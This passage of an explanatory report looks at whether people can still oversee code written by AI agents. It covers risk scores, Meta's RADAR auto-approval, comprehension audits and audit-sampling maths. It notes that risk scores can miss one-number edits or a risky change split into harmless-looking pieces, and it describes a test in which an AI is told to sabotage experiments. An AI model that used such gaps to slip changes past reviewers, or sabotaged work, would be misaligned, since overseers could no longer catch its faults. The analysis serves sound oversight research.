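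Monperrus argues against human reviewers without running a new experiment. He relies partly on Microsoft's finding that few of reviewers' comments concern defects, but that finding doesn't measure how many defects they catch. Requiring agents to agree also helps less if they miss the same faults, as Opus and Haiku often did when Shen and colleagues tested them.

His exception for unseen requirements is sensible but hard to apply. Perhaps none of the agents that raised the shop's retry limit knew about the 60-second rule, and the change looked like a small adjustment to a setting. The system would send the change to a person only if it detected that information was missing.

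Developers' wishes are close to this position. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) describes research in which developers wanted AI to flag risky changes and security problems, but not to merge code or take final responsibility. It also cites other research in which developers ideally wanted to spend about 7% of their time reviewing. These wishes conflict if agents produce many changes that need a person's final decision.

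### Checking results instead of code

Like StrongDM's team, people can also decide what the software should do and check whether it does. Their workload then depends on how many goals and results they have to check, not on how many lines the agents write.

This is reasonable when harm shows quickly and the team can undo it. If a change makes the shop's pages load slowly, someone can notice within minutes and restore the old version. But it took seven months for anyone at the shop to connect a complaint with the retry limit, and fixing the code can't undo the leak of a customer list. Romanchuk and Bondar similarly limit their argument to decisions that are irreversible or would do serious harm if wrong.

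Even if a team notices a failure quickly, a person may still have to repair it. A team that has spent a year checking results without reading the code may see that the checkout is broken but not know where to start fixing it.

### What AI labs report about their own work

AI labs use AI to write more of their code than most companies do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

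At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they can merge. The company estimates that if this reviewer had read every past change, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed those bugs, so this would have been an improvement, but about two-thirds of the bugs would still have got through.

Once AI code matches human quality, Anthropic expects people to stop writing code and only review it. It warns that if reviewers can't keep up, human review will slow AI development. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened inside the company.

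According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request, while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". People therefore still supervise this work, but the definition doesn't require them to understand what they approve.

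Google has said that AI generates 75% of its new code and engineers approve it. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Steering can mean giving an agent better instructions, so the 88% figure doesn't measure how many changes people read.

AI writes about 80% of the code at OpenAI, according to an interview with Greg Brockman that Bodkin and colleagues cite. They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are individual accounts, and the labs may have stricter rules for some of their code.

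The labs also report how often staff correct or interrupt AI. At Anthropic the rate has fallen for a year, which the company treats as a sign of better work. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that such figures don't show whether staff understand the code or only react to its results. They found no lab that had published a measure of how well its staff understand what agents produce.

### How risk scores choose what people read

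If people can read only some changes, a model can score each one by how likely it is to cause trouble, and people can review those with the highest scores. Meta uses such a model, called the Diff Risk Score. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that would cause an incident in live software.

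Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes, 20 of which would cause incidents. A score that good would divide them like this:

| | All changes | Changes that would cause an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for a person to read | 1,000 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 8 |

Relying on the score leaves eight dangerous changes unread and gives people 988 harmless ones to read. Flagging more changes would miss fewer dangerous ones but give people more to read.

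Flagging a dangerous change also helps only if the reviewer notices what is wrong with it. If reviewers spotted half of the dangerous changes they read, they would stop six of the 20, and the other 14 would reach customers. Reading a random 10% of changes instead would stop only about one.

Faults that are hard for people to spot can also be hard to detect with a risk score. The edit to the shop's retry limit changed only one number, and a change that small could easily rank among the safest. Someone could also split a risky change into pieces that each look harmless.

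### Meta's experience with automatic approval

Meta adopted automatic approval because its reviewers were falling behind. Over a year, the number of lines per human-merged change grew by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer per month grew by 51%. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of that growth to AI agents. If the two increases apply to the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as many lines per month. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

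Meta's system, RADAR, combines the risk score with several other checks:

1. It identifies where a change came from. If an ordinary program made it by fixed rules, people approve the program once and its changes skip the risk score and AI review. An AI tool working from a stored prompt needs 60 days without an incident, few reverts and few human rejections. It can also merge only a limited number of changes a day.
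2. RADAR excludes certain code, including open-source code and code subject to financial-reporting law.
3. It compares the risk score with a threshold. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify. For AI tools the threshold is usually the safest 20%, or the safest 50% for prompts with a good record.
4. An AI reviewer reads the code. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that every part is a safe kind of edit, such as removing unused code. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person.
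5. An AI tool's change then merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. People can merge their own approved changes immediately. Some of these get a human review afterwards, and those that meet stricter criteria get none.

RADAR's changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and developers reverted them at a third of the rate. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. Houck interprets this as 3.3 times faster, or about 70% less time.

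Selection alone can produce a large difference in incident rates. In the example of 10,000 changes, 1.2% of the flagged changes would cause an incident but only 0.09% of the others, so the rates differ by a factor of more than 13 before any review. RADAR applies many exclusions in addition to its score, which could widen the gap. The rates also cover every change RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't merge.

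According to a footnote in the paper, experts apparently examined each incident and judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. If so, leaving those changes unread did no harm, though it's hard to judge afterwards what a reviewer would have noticed.

The closest thing to a test of the selection method was a change in the threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues don't give the earlier rate, and other parts of the system may have changed at the same time. They saw no decline in safety after the threshold changed, but didn't test the effect statistically. A better test would send a random sample of the changes RADAR approves to human reviewers and count the faults they find.

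Adams and colleagues also looked at whether automatic approval stops people learning from each other's code. They consider the trade-off favourable for now, because the changes RADAR handles differ from the ones people usually review, but warn that it may not stay favourable as the system takes on more.

### How much understanding does a supervisor need?

A person can read every change that a risk score selects and still lack the knowledge to judge them. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the minimum understanding of a task that a person must keep to oversee an AI system that does it. They call oversight below this threshold "empty oversight", because the person can still stop the system but can't tell when to stop it or what to do next.

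A software developer above the threshold would need to know what must always be true of the program, how it can fail, and why it was designed that way, but wouldn't need to remember the grammar of a programming language. At the online shop, someone would have to know that no customer should pay twice and that preventing this depends on the reference number.

Lin and colleagues argue that people lose this understanding because AI gives them finished solutions, so they get less practice at building their own. They also no longer go through the intermediate steps where someone would have questioned an assumption. While the AI works well, it makes up for what people no longer know, so nobody notices the loss. More accurate AI doesn't solve this, because rarer failures give people even less practice.

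This differs from automation bias. A sceptical reviewer who suspects that every change is faulty may still be unable to find the fault.

Lin and colleagues also expect oversight to fail suddenly once understanding drops below the threshold. They don't measure this, and a gradual decline could look the same. If a team's knowledge faded steadily for a year and the first serious fault came in December, oversight would seem to have collapsed in December. Either way, a company would have to test people before a crisis to find out how much they still understood.

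### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose such a test, called a comprehension audit, for the labs that build the most advanced AI. Independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of work to find out whether they understand it. The work might be an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the lab trains models. A single piece of work could include hundreds of pull requests, so the audit suits an agent team's output better than reviewing each change does.

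The audit would work as follows:

1. Auditors spend long enough inside the lab to learn its systems, and follow its work as it progresses.
2. They choose some work at random, and some because it is important or shows signs of little human attention.
3. They study it without telling the people responsible, and prepare questions.
4. They call a meeting at short notice, lasting perhaps 90 minutes. The contributors can use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions.
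5. The auditors write a report and give a grade. The contributors can ask for corrections and appeal to a review board.

Contributors need a thorough understanding of the design, how the software behaves and why they made their main decisions, as well as good familiarity with the findings and analysis. They don't have to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, because researchers don't know. No one person has to know everything, but someone in the meeting must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. Contributors must have had this understanding when they approved the work, so learning it just for the meeting doesn't count.

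| Result | When auditors give it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone can explain every important aspect | Auditors may recommend improvements |
| Conditional pass | There is a gap in a less critical area, or an expert has recently left | A manager must close the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | There is a serious gap in an important area | Development and dependent releases stop until the team closes the gap |
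| Unable to assess | The meeting didn't happen in time | The same restrictions apply until it does |

A unit that repeatedly failed audits, or failed them in critical systems, would lose permission to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases. The lab must not punish individuals or lower their performance ratings because of a failed audit.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a case they invented with Claude's help. A team has built a tool that tests different training settings and automatically passes the best model to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, people reviewed every pull request and all the tests passed. The team leader explains the design well. When the auditor asks about runs that stop early, the leader says the tool leaves them out of the ranking.

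The auditor asks to see where that happens. A colleague opens the code and finds that the tool fills in missing results with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether one has. The team fails the audit, and the tool can't pass on any more models until the team finds out and fixes the code.

In a second invented case, an engineer can't explain a strange test result but knows the possible causes and has recorded the decision not to investigate. The team passes despite some faulty reasoning, because the audit tests understanding, not whether people made the best decision.

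### Human attention in AI research repositories

To see whether people are paying less attention, Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. By the end, about 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI, but many AI tools leave none.

The share of merged pull requests reviewed by a person barely fell. It stayed near 80% for pull requests with no detected AI use. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower where AI use was detected, but weighting repositories by their number of contributors eliminated this gap.

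The rate of review comments fell much more. In early 2024, reviewers wrote about four comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, pull requests without detected AI use received comments at 46% of that rate, and those with detected AI use at 36%.

Each line got less visible attention, but reviewers weren't necessarily doing less work. The median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024, so comments per contributor could have risen by about 30% even as comments per line halved. Some of the extra lines may also need little discussion, since the count includes automatically generated files.

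Accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter received the least review. People reviewed about half of their pull requests in early 2024 and fewer than 30% in 2026. Part of that drop came from different repositories entering the data, because the share was about 40% in repositories active throughout. Bodkin and colleagues identified these accounts by volume alone, so they can't say how many used agents. But agent teams often work through a single account, and many would exceed 300 pull requests within days.

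### How many audits does it take to find a problem?

Auditors can't examine everything, so they need to know how large a sample will reveal a problem. Suppose a share f of a lab's work would fail an audit, and auditors choose pieces at random. Each piece passes with probability 1 − f. If the results are independent, the chance that all n pieces pass is

(1 − f)ⁿ

The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to d, the detection probability the auditors want, and solving for n gives

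n = ln(1 − d) ÷ ln(1 − f)

If 5% of the work would fail an audit, auditors need 45 audits for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure (ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.95) = 44.9, rounded up). If only 0.1% would fail, they need 2,302.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
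| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

These numbers hold only if auditors recognise every failure in the changes they audit. If they recognised only 80% of failures, a 5% failure rate would look like 4%, and they would need 57 audits instead of 45.

Random sampling is therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding, which is what Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits to detect, but it is likely to miss rare problems, however serious. If one change in a thousand could leak customers' data, 45 random checks would have about a 4% chance of including such a change. The formula also gives catastrophic and trivial failures the same weight. After finding one failure in a sample, the lab would still have to look for others.

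Auditors can do better by sampling some areas more heavily. If the shop knows double charges can come only from its payment code, and that code changed 50 times this year, someone can read all 50 changes. This works for dangers people can locate in advance, but others may be in code that nobody thought was important.

The same mathematics shows how long a team should keep checking before it stops. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models someone who checks an AI's work for a single important error. Checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below

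(average time to find an error) ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing one found in time)

If finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and a missed one takes up ten hours, the threshold error rate is 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below this, a team needs 352 checks in a row without an error. A rule of thumb for the number of checks is three divided by the threshold error rate. If a missed error takes up 100 hours, the team needs almost 3,600 checks.

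The result applies only to the kind of work the team checked, and a new model could make the old record irrelevant. Meta applies the same reasoning when it requires an AI tool to have a clean record before the tool can skip human review. However, Meta judges that record by incidents and reverts, which can miss faults nobody has noticed.

Stopping a review too early can look like an improvement. In Lijo's model, someone who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes per task, but has a net loss of 33.5 minutes once the missed errors are counted. He saw the same pattern in an experiment in which AI reviewers checked short reports based on company filings. When he told them that the writer made a tenth as many errors as it did, they checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the reports, instead of none.

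### Objections to comprehension audits

Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which would give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of the work would fail an audit. The pilot would take two auditors about 1,000 hours between them and lab staff about 150 hours, which is a small amount of work for a large AI lab. If the failure rate were 0.1%, the same chance of finding a failure would require 2,302 audits. At the pilot's pace, these would take more than 100,000 auditor hours, and two auditors would need 22 years. The method would be expensive for ordinary companies, and few people have both the technical knowledge and the independence to be auditors.

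Staff could try to pass without understanding their work, by studying the code just before the meeting or using AI to prepare answers. The short notice and follow-up questions make this harder. It would still be hard to tell whether a contributor understood the code when they approved it or learned it later.

If each aspect needs only one person who understands it, people could also miss problems that arise when aspects interact. At the shop, one developer might understand retries and another the stock code, without either realising that the two pieces of code together could sell one item twice. Auditors are supposed to ask how the parts work together, but they would have to think to ask about this combination.

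Auditors may also go easy on a lab that pays them or controls their access, and labs may weaken the rules when competitors move faster. Bodkin and colleagues want outside bodies to choose and oversee the auditors, and eventually want the law to require audits. For now, labs take part voluntarily, so a lab could ignore a failed audit.

Monperrus would probably object that people don't need to understand routine changes if agents can check them. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone can make a strong case that such review is safe. The disagreement is partly about how much harm an unread change could do. An unread fix to a shop's page layout can do little damage, while a flaw in how a lab trains its next model could be hard to detect and correct.

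A pilot might not settle whether audits work. If every team passed, the staff might understand their work well, or the questions might be too easy. A trial could also measure whether teams facing audits later release fewer serious faults, but it would need far more than 22 audits because such faults are rare.

An audit also doesn't show whether anyone would stop a bad change. Bodkin and colleagues describe a separate proposal for testing that, in which a lab tells an AI system to sabotage experiments and checks whether the lab's oversight would catch it. The online shop could similarly add a known fault to a few pull requests, block them from release, and count how many its reviewers reject.
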